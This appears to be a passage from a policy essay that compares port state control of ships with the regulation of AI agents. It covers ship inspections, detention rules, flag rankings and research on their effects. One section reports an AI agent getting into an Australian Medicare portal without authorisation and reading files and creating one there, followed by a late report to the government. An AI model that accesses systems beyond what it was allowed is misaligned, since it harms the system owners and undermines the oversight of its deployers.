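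Authorities did better against users inside their own territory. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority warned that organisations in the Netherlands could face heavy fines if they did the same. Clearview says it has no customers in the Union. If so, Europe has largely closed its market to the company, though from the United States Clearview can still collect photographs of Europeans. A company that needs European customers would have much more reason to comply.

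### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

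The portal's server accepted instructions through its public interface without a password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

Australia learned of the breach from the company, and slowly:

- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, during a review of billions of past agent runs.
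- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff read the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed that the weakness was real.

The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting.

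Australia had full control over its own server and could repair it without anyone's permission. The government relied heavily on OpenAI's account for almost everything else, such as what the agent had been told to do and what it had copied.

Prosecution was a much weaker option. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on 24 September that the government would seek urgent advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an agent cannot legally hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company or a person had the mental element of the crime, which is very hard if the agent did something nobody directed or foresaw. In November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken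 any Australian law (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI will face no criminal penalties.

The American oil cases suggest a way to prosecute without proving intent, and Australia is moving towards it. The government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents rapidly or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). With such a law, prosecutors could charge a company over a late or false report without showing that anyone intended the break-in. The government is also considering making it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model it developed.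 It expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

McGuirk reports that the planned standards would apply to frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, so the standards would be a condition of entry, much like a port state's. OpenAI has customers there, so it would have a commercial reason to comply. A deployer with no Australian customers could ignore the regulator, and its agent could still try the same portal.

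Australia was fairly lucky that the breach came from OpenAI, a well-known company from an allied country. The company eventually reported itself and apologised. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert argues that the breach disproves the assumption that a company's home country reliably predicts how its AI will behave. That is a good reason to inspect agents from every country, not only those from havens. The home country still matters after something goes wrong, though, because a deployer sheltered by an uncooperative state might never have reported the breach.

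### Local power without common standards

States have something like a port state's power over the access points on their territory. Australia can tell its agencies which automated visitors to accept, and France can set conditions for banks and hosting companies in France. Neither country needs the consent of the deployer's home country, but an agent that uses none of these local services may escape these rules.

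AI largely lacks an equivalent of SOLAS and MARPOL. Governments are still discussing common AI standards, and the existing ones cover only parts of the problem. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, but it is voluntary and Meta has refused to sign. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime obliges its members, including Australia, the United States and Argentina, to criminalise break-ins to computer systems. However, it covers only intentional access, which raises the same difficulty as in the Medicare case.

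"No more favourable treatment" is hard to apply without an agreed standard, because there is no common set of requirements to extend to deployers from other countries. States would also find it harder to answer accusations of discrimination. If France told its banks to refuse an Argentine company's agent, Argentina could reply that the agent had broken only a French rule. Panama cannot easily make that complaint about a defective lifeboat, because lifeboat standards are agreed internationally.

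A state can still act alone, as the United States did when it required double hulls on oil tankers. Tanker owners complied because they wanted to deliver oil to America, and the international rule followed. A country with a smaller market would have less leverage, since a deployer of AI agents might give up its customers there.

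## How port inspectors select, inspect, detain and ban ships

The members of the Paris MoU use the same inspection rules, share their results and enforce each other's bans, which makes up for the limited leverage of any one small country. If Belgium bans a ship, the ship also loses access to ports in Canada, Romania and the rest of the region, except any in its own flag state.

According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found at least one defect in 60 per cent of them but detained the ship in only 688 (4.18 per cent). The authorities issued 19 bans.

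An invented example shows how a case can get that far. An 18-year-old bulk carrier flying the flag of Togo is about to arrive in Rotterdam.

### Which ships to inspect

Before the ship arrives, the Dutch authorities can look it up in THETIS, the database where all members record their inspections. The European Maritime Safety Agency hosts it in Lisbon, according to a press release from the Paris MoU (2026). THETIS combines past inspections with reports of ships' arrivals and departures, calculates each ship's risk profile and lists the ships due for inspection.

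The risk profile is a points system in which five or more points currently make a ship high-risk, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*. The points will change under the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024), which EU countries must put into national law by 6 July 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3099* (2024). The Paris MoU plans to change its own rules on the same date.

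| Factor | Points now | Points from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger ship, bulk carrier, or oil, gas or chemical tanker | 2 | 1 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 | 1 |
| Flag with a poor detention record | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Certifying organisation with a poor record | 1 | 1 |
| Operating company with a poor record | 2 | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in 36 months | 1 | 1 |
| More than six defects at one inspection in 36 months | none | 1 |
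| More than two environmental defects at one inspection in 36 months | none | 1 |

The bulk carrier gets two points for its type, one for its age and one for its flag. If its company and certifying organisation have average records, it has four points, one short of high risk.

The company's score is based on how the defects and detentions on all its ships over 36 months compare with the regional average, according to the UK P&I Club, an insurer that shipowners own jointly. A ban on any of the ships lowers the score, so one badly run ship can bring more inspections for the others.

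The points for ship type do not closely follow detention rates. In 2025 inspectors detained oil tankers in 2.68 per cent of inspections and gas carriers in 1.40 per cent, both well below average. The rate for general cargo ships was 6.78 per cent, yet they get no points for their type, probably because an accident on a tanker or passenger ship can do far more damage. The new rules give less weight to ship type and more to a ship's own record.

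A ship is low-risk only if it meets all of a separate set of criteria. Its flag must have a good detention record and have undergone an IMO audit, although from 2027 the audit requirement is replaced by a requirement that the flag state has ratified all the relevant conventions. Its company and certifying organisation must both be in the top category, and the EU must recognise the organisation. The ship must have been inspected at least once in the past 36 months, with no detentions and no more than five defects at any inspection. Every ship that is neither high-risk nor low-risk is standard-risk. The bulk carrier cannot become low-risk while it flies Togo's flag, however well its owner maintains it.

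The Danish Maritime Authority's *Inspection intervals* gives the time between compulsory inspections:

- **High risk:** six months.
- **Standard risk:** one year.
- **Low risk:** three years.

Once the interval has passed, the ship is "Priority I" and the next port state must inspect it. For some months before that, it is "Priority II" and a port state may inspect it but doesn't have to. Priority II starts after five months for a high-risk ship, ten for a standard-risk ship and 24 for a low-risk ship. If Spanish inspectors last visited the bulk carrier 13 months ago, it is Priority I in Rotterdam.

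Some events make an inspection compulsory, however recently the ship was last inspected. They include a collision on the way to port, an accusation of illegal dumping, a report from another member state, and the ship's absence from the database. After other events, such as a complaint from a crew member or a warning from a harbour pilot, the authorities decide whether to inspect.

Each member country has a "fair share" of the region's inspections to complete. Under the revised directive, a country may miss up to 10 per cent of the Priority I ships that call at its ports. If more Priority I ships call than its share covers, it may miss up to 40 per cent of them, as long as it completes its share. It may also skip a ship that calls only at night or too briefly for an inspection, though it must find a way to inspect ships that regularly come at night. A risky ship can therefore go uninspected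 at one port, but it will still be overdue for inspection at the next.

### What inspectors look at

Every visit includes at least an initial inspection. The inspector checks the ship's papers, such as safety certificates, crew qualifications and the oil record book. The revised directive lists 56 kinds of document, though no ship needs all of them. The inspector also walks around the ship and must be satisfied with its overall condition, including the engine room, the crew's quarters and hygiene.

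An inspector who has "clear grounds" carries out a more detailed inspection. Clear grounds are evidence that, in the inspector's professional judgement, justifies a closer look at the ship, its equipment or its crew, such as a missing certificate or a crew that cannot carry out a fire drill. The more detailed inspection can cover the ship's construction, equipment, staffing, living conditions and operating procedures.

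Under SOLAS, a port state must accept a valid certificate unless it has clear grounds to believe that the ship does not match it. A single visible discrepancy between the ship and its certificate is enough. The requirement for clear grounds protects owners from arbitrary searches and gives some weight to the flag state's certification.

High-risk ships get an expanded inspection, which covers a fixed list of items, when their inspections are due. So do passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers more than 12 years old, which is why the bulk carrier in Rotterdam gets one even though it is only standard-risk. Inspectors do not need clear grounds for an expanded inspection. From 2027, at least two inspectors must carry it out where possible.

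Inspectors recorded 51,797 defects in 2025. Fire safety accounted for 16.8 per cent of them, more than any other part of the rules, including 1,609 defects in fire doors and similar openings.

The directive states that a port inspection is not a survey for issuing certificates and that the inspector's report is not a certificate. The owner, the flag state and the organisation that certified the ship remain responsible for its condition, so an owner cannot use a clean report from Rotterdam as proof that the ship is safe.

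### Detention and repair

When inspectors find minor defects, they usually set a deadline for repairs and let the ship go. They detain a ship when its defects clearly endanger safety, health or the environment, which could be the case if several fire doors will not close and the emergency fire pump will not start. In 2025, each detention involved an average of almost seven defects that were grounds for detaining the ship, which suggests that few ships were detained for a single defect.

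The ship must then stay until the owner has fixed the serious defects. The owner can appeal, but the detention continues in the meantime.

Sometimes the port has no suitable yard, and the ship has to sail elsewhere for repairs. An owner could use that voyage to slip back into trade. The Paris MoU's *Refusal of Access (Banning) Procedure and Notification Checklist* (2020) tries to prevent this with several conditions:

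- The flag state, or an organisation acting for it, must confirm that the ship may make the voyage.
- The company must show written confirmation of a repair contract or of the equipment it has ordered.
- The ship must normally sail without cargo and do no business on the way.
- The authorities at the repair port must agree to receive the ship and tell the detaining port when it arrives.

The yard must normally be able to start work within seven days of the ship's arrival. The yard can be outside the region, but the ship then faces another inspection at its first Paris MoU port after the repairs.

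### The ladder of bans

If inspectors detain the bulk carrier again the following year, it gets a fifth point and becomes a high-risk ship, which the authorities must inspect every six months. A third detention within 36 months of the first leads to a ban, because the ship's flag state, Togo, is on the Paris MoU's Black List of flags with poor records. For ships with flags on the Grey List, the middle category, the period is 24 months. The ban starts when the ship leaves port after its repairs.

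Each new ban is harder to lift than the one before:

1. The first ban lasts at least three months.
2. The second lasts at least 12 months.
3. The third lasts at least 24 months. The authorities can lift it only if the ship then has a White List flag, a certifying organisation that a member state recognises and a company in the top category. Otherwise it becomes permanent.
4. Under the current rules, any detention after the third ban makes the ship's exclusion permanent.

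A ban lasts until the country that imposed it lifts it. The company must apply to that country, supply a statement from the flag state's own administration that the ship meets the conventions, and pay for an expanded inspection. A statement from a private certifying organisation is not accepted, which gives a flag state that has ignored the ship a reason to look at it.

The *Acorus*, a cargo ship under the Moldovan flag, failed the re-inspection that could have lifted its ban. According to gCaptain's *Cargo Ship MV Acorus Banned from Paris MoU for One Year* (2017), the ship had been banned since July 2017. Greek inspectors re-inspected it in Piraeus that November and detained it, which led to a new one-year ban. Earlier detentions count towards a new ban if they are recent enough, so one more can be sufficient.

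The authorities issued 45 bans between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 were for failing to go to the agreed repair yard, and one was for leaving port while under detention. Panama-flagged ships received seven bans in 5,731 inspections, while Cameroon-flagged ships received six in 138.

The European Parliament and Council have made the rules on banning ships stricter in two ways and more lenient in one. At present, repeated detentions do not lead to a first ban for ships with White List flags. From 2027, these ships will face one after three detentions in 24 months, like ships in the middle category. Ships that escape detention or fail to go to the required repair yard will also be banned for at least 12 months, whereas the current procedure sets no minimum. However, a ship detained again after a third ban can get another 24-month ban instead of a permanent one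 if its flag is in the top category and an EU-recognised organisation certified the ship.

### How a flag gets onto the Black List

The Paris MoU lists flags by their detention record over three years. It leaves out flags with fewer than 30 inspections and uses a statistical test to separate a poor record from chance. Ranking flags simply by the percentage of inspections that end in detention would be unfair to small fleets, because one detention in five inspections is a rate of 20 per cent but could easily be bad luck.

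The test produces two limits for each flag:

Black-to-grey limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

Grey-to-white limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

N is the flag's number of inspections and p is the Paris MoU's yardstick detention rate, 7 per cent. The value of z is 1.645, which corresponds to a certainty level of 95 per cent. The 0.5 corrects for detentions being counted in whole numbers.

For a flag with 100 inspections, Np is 7 and the square root is about 2.55. Multiplying 2.55 by 1.645 and adding 0.5 gives about 4.7, so the limits are about 11.7 and 2.3. A flag with 12 or more detentions goes on the Black List, one with two or fewer goes on the White List, and one with three to 11 goes on the Grey List.

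Togo had 28 detentions in 213 inspections between 2023 and 2025, above its upper limit of 22. It is one of ten flags on the current Black List. Another 19 are on the Grey List and 40 are on the White List. A flag with fewer than 50 inspections could not reach the White List on the formula alone, because its lower limit would be below zero. Poland and Canada are on the White List anyway, with no detentions in 43 and 35 inspections respectively.

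The Paris MoU ranks flags on the Black List by raising the yardstick three percentage points at a time and repeating the test. The worst flag is Cameroon, with 44 detentions in 138 inspections. Its record would still count as significantly worse until the yardstick reached about 25 per cent. Togo is in the mildest Black List band, so its ships get one point for their flag instead of two.

The explanatory note describes flags above the upper limit as "significantly worse than average", but the average detention rate over the three years was about 4 per cent, not 7 per cent. A flag can therefore do worse than average and still be on the White List, as Panama is with a rate of 5.9 per cent. Panama moved up from the Grey List in the latest ranking, after its detentions over three years fell from 390 in the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2024* to 338.

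This leniency may soon end. The current lists apply until 6 July 2027, according to the Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List*, and new lists of high, medium and low performance will then replace them. The method for assessing certifying organisations will compare each with the actual average, and the Paris MoU describes it as consistent with the method for flags. If the thresholds are the same, a flag will need a below-average detention rate to reach the top list. On the 2023–2025 figures, neither Panama nor Liberia, at 4.4 per cent, would qualify. Their ships could no longer be low-risk, and even the best of them would face compulsory inspections every year instead of every three years.

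### Why the certifying organisations have a ranking too

Many flag states authorise recognised organisations, mostly private classification societies such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, to survey most of their ships and issue certificates on their behalf. Shipowners generally choose the society and pay its fees, so a society that wants more customers has a reason to be lenient. One society can also work for many flags, so a ranking of flags alone might not reveal that its certificates are unreliable.

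The Paris MoU therefore uses the same formula for these organisations, but with a yardstick of 2 per cent and a minimum of 60 inspections. The yardstick is lower because the ranking counts only detentions for which inspectors hold the organisation responsible. DNV had 26 of these in 18,350 inspections between 2023 and 2025, which put it in the top category. The Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 11 in 273 inspections and is in the lowest category.

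Inspectors now have to judge whether a serious defect is the fault of the recognised organisation (RO). According to the Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*, from July 2027 the ranking will instead link each such defect to whoever issued or endorsed the relevant certificate. An organisation will be in the lowest category if its detention rate is at least twice the average. The Paris MoU will use separate criteria for organisations with few inspections, so that one detention does not immediately put them in the lowest category.

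The new method should make the results more consistent, because inspectors in different countries may judge responsibility differently. But it will also count defects against an organisation that did its job properly, since a fire door can pass a survey in January and break in March. Comparing each organisation with the average partly corrects for this, because wear and tear affects all of their ships, but organisations whose customers have older ships are still at a disadvantage.

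### What the system depends on

Renaming a ship does not erase its records, because each sizeable merchant ship keeps the same seven-digit IMO number from construction to scrapping, even if its name, flag or owner changes. SOLAS requires the number to be permanently marked on the ship. The Paris MoU's *Publications* page, for example, records the end of a ban on the *Soy*, formerly the *Gulf Harvest*, under the number 8421731. Any member that learns a banned ship has changed its name or company must tell the country that imposed the ban.

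The number's last digit also serves as a check against copying errors. Multiplying the first six digits of 8421731 by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and adding the results gives 121, which ends in the same digit as the number. Anyone can work out a number that passes, so the check does not stop forgery. Inspectors can be fairly confident of a ship's identity mainly because the number belongs to a large steel hull that is expensive to replace. AI agents have no equivalent of the hull, and a deployer can start another copy of the same agent in minutes.

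Inspectors also need to be able to see what is wrong. They can test a fire pump, measure a corroded plate or ask the crew to lower a lifeboat. In a campaign on ballast water between September and November 2025, the Paris MoU (2026) found that most ships had the right documents, but often the treatment system was not working properly or the crew did not know the procedures. It is much harder to tell from a short examination how an AI agent will behave, because the same agent can act well in a test and badly on another task.

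The risk of delay gives owners a reason to fix defects before their ships reach port. A detained ship earns nothing, while its owner still has to pay the crew, the lenders and often the port. If the cargo is late, the customer may demand compensation or hire another ship next time. The inspectors only have to keep the ship where it is. They do not have to prove an offence in court or collect a fine from a company abroad, which the European privacy authorities struggled to do with Clearview AI. Stopping one AI agent would put much less pressure on a deployer who could quickly run another.

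An inspection can affect a ship beyond the port where it took place, because the records are shared. Under the revised directive, members must send inspection results to THETIS as soon as the report is complete, and validate them for publication within 72 hours. Where feasible, the person who validates them must not have taken part in the inspection. Inspectors in Antwerp can then see what their colleagues found in Rotterdam. The public can see the results too, on the Paris MoU's website and on Equasis, a free database of ships, so a company can check the bulk carrier's detentions before hiring it.

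## What inspection has done to substandard shipping

Port inspections make owners repair dangerous defects. It is harder to establish whether fewer ships sink, burn or run aground as a result, because nobody can count the accidents an inspection prevented. Researchers have instead compared the accident records of similar ships, or followed the same ship from one inspection to the next.

### Inspections and accidents

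Sabine Knapp's *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety* (2007), a doctoral thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, combines data on 183,000 port inspections and 11,000 casualties (accidents to ships). Knapp found that inspections had a measurable effect on the probability of a very serious casualty, which the IMO defines as one involving the loss of a ship, a death or severe pollution. Inspections had no measurable effect on serious or less serious casualties. This may be because much of what inspectors check, such as fire pumps and lifeboats, limits the damage from an accident but does little to prevent one.

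Inspectors pick the riskier ships, so inspected ships could have more accidents than uninspected ones even if every inspection did some good. In a second analysis, Knapp therefore looked only at inspected ships. She matched ships that had a casualty within six months of an inspection with "twins" that had none. The twins had the same age group, size group, classification society and hull type, and their builders and owners came from the same countries.

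Knapp then estimated each ship's probability of a casualty with a logit model:

P(casualty) = e^(xβ) / (1 + e^(xβ))

Here x stands for the ship's characteristics and inspection history, and β for the model's weight on each. A positive weight means a casualty becomes more likely as that item increases.

The results were mixed:

- **Time between inspections:** Ships with longer gaps had more serious and less serious casualties. The weight of 0.1526 for serious casualties implies that doubling the gap raises the odds by about 11 per cent. For very serious casualties the gap made no significant difference.
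- **Defects:** Each additional fire-safety defect on a ship's record went with about 3 per cent higher odds of a serious casualty, and each defect in its safety management with about 4 per cent.
- **Detentions:** A history of detentions in the Paris MoU region had no significant link with casualties of any severity.

The first result is the most encouraging for port states. Knapp found that ships with shorter gaps between inspections had fewer accidents, even though inspectors visit risky ships more often. But ships with long gaps may also trade in places with more dangerous waters or weaker authorities. The lack of an effect for very serious casualties is weak evidence either way, because that model included only 161 of them, compared with 1,362 serious ones.

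The result for detentions is harder to interpret. If inspectors detain the dangerous ships, those ships should have more accidents later, but detention may also make owners repair them, which could cancel out the difference.

Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, attribute the limited usefulness of such research to poor accident data and the difficulty of connecting the cause of an accident with the findings of an earlier inspection. They also note that port states try to predict which ships inspectors will detain, when arguably they should try to predict which ships will have accidents. They still credit port state control with a major role in the general fall in accidents. Researchers commonly hold this view, with more confidence than the direct evidence supports.

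### Defects at the next inspection

Defects are much more common than accidents, so researchers can measure changes in defects using fewer ships. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) uses 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration between 1996 and 2001. In 874 cases of repeated inspection, it estimates that the number of defects fell by 63 per cent from one inspection to the next.

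This is a large fall, and some of it must be real, because inspectors order owners to repair the defects they find. Some of it could be chance. Suppose a ship usually has about three defects, but inspectors happen to find six. At the next inspection they will probably find about three, a fall of 50 per cent without any lasting improvement. To separate the effect of inspection from chance, researchers would need to compare these ships with similar ones that were not inspected the first time, but those ships have no first count of defects.

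The later study by Mejia and colleagues shows how much the results of single inspections vary. It covers 42,071 inspections in the Indian Ocean region between 2002 and 2009, more than half of them in Australia. About half of the bulk carriers with no defects at one inspection had some at the next. Among ships with defects, more than 70 per cent of gas carriers had fewer at the next inspection, but only about 55 per cent of general cargo ships did.

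The same kinds of defect also tended to recur. Controlling for a ship's age and type, a defect in its fire-fighting or life-saving equipment made another of that kind about 17 percentage points more likely at the next inspection. The figures for structural defects and for living and working conditions were almost as high. Management defects showed no significant tendency to recur, perhaps because correcting procedures costs an owner less than repairing steel.

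Ships more than 25 years old were about 40 percentage points more likely to have a structural defect than ships under five. Repairs on an old ship are expensive, and its owner may expect to scrap it soon. An inspection can therefore reduce the number of defects on a badly maintained ship without making it well maintained.

### How much depends on the inspector

Counting defects works well only if different inspectors would record the same ones. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 32,206 inspections from 2014 and 2015 in 25 anonymised European countries. All 25 worked under the same EU directive, yet two detained no ships and another detained 11.8 per cent of the ships it inspected.

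Some countries receive worse ships than others, but large differences between countries remained after adjustment for each ship's type, age and flag and for the type of inspection. For comparable ships, the probability of detention was about 11 percentage points higher in the strictest country than in the most lenient. The widest gap between countries in the probability of finding any defect was 48.5 percentage points.

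Whether inspectors found a defect depended more on the ship than on the inspecting country. Differences between countries explained 6.5 per cent of the variation, and adding the ships' characteristics raised this to 22.1 per cent. Knapp, who compared whole regions of the world, had attributed differences in detention mainly to the port states and how they treated defects. The two findings are compatible if inspection practice varies less within Europe than between continents.

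The size of the inspection team had a striking relationship with the result:

| Inspectors on board | Share of inspections | Average defects | Ships detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 56.8% | 1.9 | 1.7% |
| Two | 36.9% | 2.8 | 4.3% |
| Three or more | 6.3% | 4.6 | 13.8% |

After adjusting for the ships' characteristics, two inspectors were 3.8 percentage points more likely than one to detain a ship, and three or more were 14 points more likely. Graziano and colleagues suggest that a larger team can examine particular areas more closely. One inspector with 40 minutes might spend 20 on the bridge and lifesaving equipment, then rush through the engine room, cargo spaces and pollution records.

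But an authority may send three inspectors because it has heard that a ship is in bad condition. Graziano and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose an easy solution, which is to decide at random whether each ship due for inspection gets one, two or three inspectors. If the larger teams still found more wrong, team size would be the cause.

The inspectors' training mattered much less. For comparable ships, naval architects and engineers among the 845 inspectors were one percentage point more likely than former deck officers to take part in a detention, and former ship's engineers were half a point more likely. These former engineers also reported more defects in engines and other machinery.

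### What a detention rate measures

The yearly detention rate, the figure port authorities publish most prominently, depends not only on how dangerous ships are but also on which ships inspectors choose and how strict they are. Figures from the 22 member authorities of the Tokyo MOU, the Asia-Pacific equivalent of the Paris agreement, show how much inspectors' choices and strictness matter. The *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* states that members carried out a record 35,546 inspections that year and detained ships in 3.53 per cent of them. Members' rates ranged from zero in Mexico to 8.52 per cent in Singapore.

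| Authority | Inspections | High-risk ships | Defects found | Ships detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 528 | 88% | 88% | 8.52% |
| China | 9,894 | 49% | 95% | 6.96% |
| Japan | 4,014 | 42% | 70% | 2.52% |
| Indonesia | 3,736 | 36% | 32% | 0.99% |
| Viet Nam | 3,076 | 44% | 40% | 0.10% |

Singapore's rate is probably high in large part because its inspectors were selective. They boarded only 3 per cent of the ships that called there, and nearly nine in ten of their inspections were of high-risk ships. A port that inspected every ship would have a lower rate even if the ships calling there were just as bad.

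China's detention rate was about 70 times Viet Nam's, and selection cannot easily explain the difference because high-risk ships made up a similar share of inspections in both countries. Different inspection standards seem a much more likely explanation than some very important difference between the ships that the risk profile misses, because Chinese inspectors found defects on almost every ship they boarded and Vietnamese inspectors found them on fewer than half. China made more than half of the region's detentions, so a change in Chinese practice could move the regional rate without any change in the ships.

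The pandemic distorted the rate as well. Members of the Tokyo MOU carried out 31,372 inspections in 2019 and only 19,416 in 2020. Their detention rate fell from 3.13 per cent in 2019 to 2.31 per cent in 2021, then rose to 4.32 per cent in 2023 as inspections returned to normal.

Inspectors found an average of 2.3 defects per inspection in 2019 but only 1.8 in 2021. It is unlikely that ships were safest when the fewest inspectors were checking them. If inspectors had spent their limited time on the worst ships, they would have found more defects per inspection. They probably looked less closely or were more reluctant to hold crews in port. Some of the later rise may also reflect a real decline in the condition of ships, since owners who expected fewer checks had less reason to spend money on maintenance.

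The detention rate in the Black Sea more than doubled from 3.17 per cent in 2021 to 6.78 per cent in 2025, according to the Black Sea MoU's *Port State Control in the Black Sea Region*. The 2025 rate is the highest since 2007 and nearly double the 3.51 per cent given for 2019 in the MoU's *Annual Reports*, so the rise is not just a recovery from the pandemic. The MoU treats it as a sign of how much the region needs effective port state control.

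Detention rates vary widely within the region. Ukraine, which was at war, carried out 1,560 of the 5,117 inspections in 2025 and detained no ships. Türkiye detained ships in 22.13 per cent of its inspections. The regional detention rate depends heavily on the share of inspections done in Ukrainian ports, and without Ukraine it would have been about 9.8 per cent.

The age of the ships is also part of the explanation. Ships more than 35 years old accounted for 18 per cent of Black Sea inspections and 40 per cent of detentions. A fleet with so many old ships would have a high detention rate under almost any inspector.

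Even for ships of one type, detention rates can differ widely between regions. Inspectors detained gas carriers in 6.28 per cent of inspections in the Tokyo region in 2025, more than four times the Paris rate. Rates can also differ between regions for ships under a single flag. Maritime Cyprus' *Cyprus Fleet Port State Control Performance 2023* (2026) reports that Cypriot ships had their lowest detention ratio under the US Coast Guard.

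Detention rates are still useful. Within the European data, inspectors detained 0.9 per cent of ships less than five years old and 8.5 per cent of those over 30, and different standards alone could hardly produce that gap. Changes over time are harder to interpret. The Paris MoU reports that its detention rate rose from 4.03 to 4.18 per cent in 2025, but nobody can tell from the figure alone whether ships got worse or inspectors got better at finding the bad ones.

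Port states could learn more about what inspections achieve by checking a small random sample of ships each year, whatever their risk profile, with the same checklist and team size everywhere. A regulator that inspects AI agents would be wise to do this from the start. Otherwise, like port states, it could have many thousands of inspections on record decades later and little idea of what they achieved.

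### Other reasons for safer ships

Port inspections became more common while much else in shipping was changing. For example, governments phased out single-hulled tankers under double-hull rules that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill. A double hull can keep oil in the tanks after a minor grounding, regardless of how well ports inspect ships.

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code required companies to run their ships under a documented system for preventing accidents and correcting mistakes. It became compulsory in stages. *The ISM code in the context of Swedish port state control statistics*, by Mejia, Mukherjee and Akselsson, compared the inspection results of ships that had to adopt the code by 1998 with those of ships that did not. The paper also drew on interviews with Swedish inspectors, and concluded cautiously that the code had the potential to improve ships' performance.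 The ships with the 1998 deadline were mainly passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers, so other differences between types of ship could have affected the comparison.

Private customers and insurers check ships too. A mining or oil company that charters a ship does not want to lose its cargo, and it can hire a different ship. Knapp included ratings from Rightship, a company that vets ships for cargo owners, in the model with matched ships. Five-star ships had about one-twentieth the odds of a very serious casualty that one-star ships had. No port-state variable in the model had nearly as strong a link with casualties.

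This is good evidence that private vetters can tell safe ships from dangerous ones. It does not prove that vetting made the ships safer, because a good owner would probably have earned five stars anyway. A second private scheme, Green Award, had no significant link with very serious casualties, though Knapp thought a lack of data might explain this.

The exact contribution of each of these causes is probably impossible to measure, because they depend on one another. Port inspectors enforce the double-hull rule and the ISM Code, which would otherwise be left to flag states with little interest in enforcing them. Cargo owners can look up port inspection records before they hire a ship, so some of the benefit of inspections may come from charterers who read the results and choose another ship. A study that treats vetting as a rival explanation would miss this effect.

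### Whether open registers improved

The largest open registers now do well in the port states' rankings. The Tokyo MOU places Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas, Malta and Cyprus on its high-performance list for 2023 to 2025. The Netherlands, Sweden and Italy, all traditional maritime countries, are only on the medium list. Panama and Cyprus are also on Europe's White List.

The ranking somewhat favours large fleets. Inspectors detained Italian ships in 3.94 per cent of inspections and Panamanian ships in 4.54 per cent, yet Panama has the higher grade. A flag needs strong statistical evidence to reach the top category, and 127 inspections of Italian ships provide much less of it than 26,416 inspections of Panamanian ones. Like the Paris MoU, the Tokyo MOU uses a yardstick of 7 per cent, well above the region's average of 3.84 per cent. It plans to adopt the same new method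 as Paris in January 2028.

Ships from Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands accounted for 52 per cent of the region's inspections in 2025. These big registers largely determine the average detention rate, so comparing them with it is of limited help. Comparing how the registers have moved relative to one another is more informative. Liberia's detention rate was about average in 2023, at 4.3 per cent, and fell to 2.6 per cent by 2025. Panama's fell only from 5.0 to 4.5 per cent, and was further above the average in 2025 than in 2023. Belize is still on the low-performance list, but its rate fell from 12.2 to 7.0 per cent.

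Fu's *Deficiency performance analysis of flag states using inspection data* checks the White, Grey and Black Lists against a more elaborate model of Paris and Tokyo inspections from 2017 to 2022. The model estimates how well flag states control their ships, allowing for factors such as ship type and the kind of defect. Its results broadly agree with the lists, which makes it less likely that the lists merely reflect which types of ship each flag attracts. But the model uses the inspectors' own findings, so bias in what they record could affect both the model and the lists.

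A register can improve its ranking without making any ship safer, by refusing old ships or expelling those with repeated detentions. Their owners can then keep them at sea under a less demanding flag. The Tokyo MOU's low-performance list in Asia has 15 flags, two more than a year earlier, and includes Gambia, Cameroon, Togo, Palau and Comoros. The Tokyo MOU also reports that the number of ships detained at least three times within 12 months has been rising for three years.

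Sorting of this kind is still useful, because it puts the bad ships under a few flags that inspectors can target. It also makes an unsafe ship more expensive to run, because it is inspected more often and attracts fewer customers. But the achievement is smaller than it appears from the White List, and it is unclear how much of the big registers' good standing comes from repairs and how much from bad ships leaving.

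### DeSombre on exclusion

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre gave the best-known explanation of why open registers would raise their standards at all. Many people had expected a race to the bottom, in which registers compete for owners by demanding less and less. In her 2006 book *Flagging Standards*, DeSombre argued that shipping had seen something closer to a race to the middle. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

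1. A new register attracts owners with low costs and weak rules.
2. Others control something those owners need, such as access to ports, and can deny it to ships that fall below a standard.
3. Being shut out costs an owner more than meeting the standard, so the owner wants a flag that port states trust.
4. The register raises its standards to keep such owners, though usually not to the level of the strictest states.

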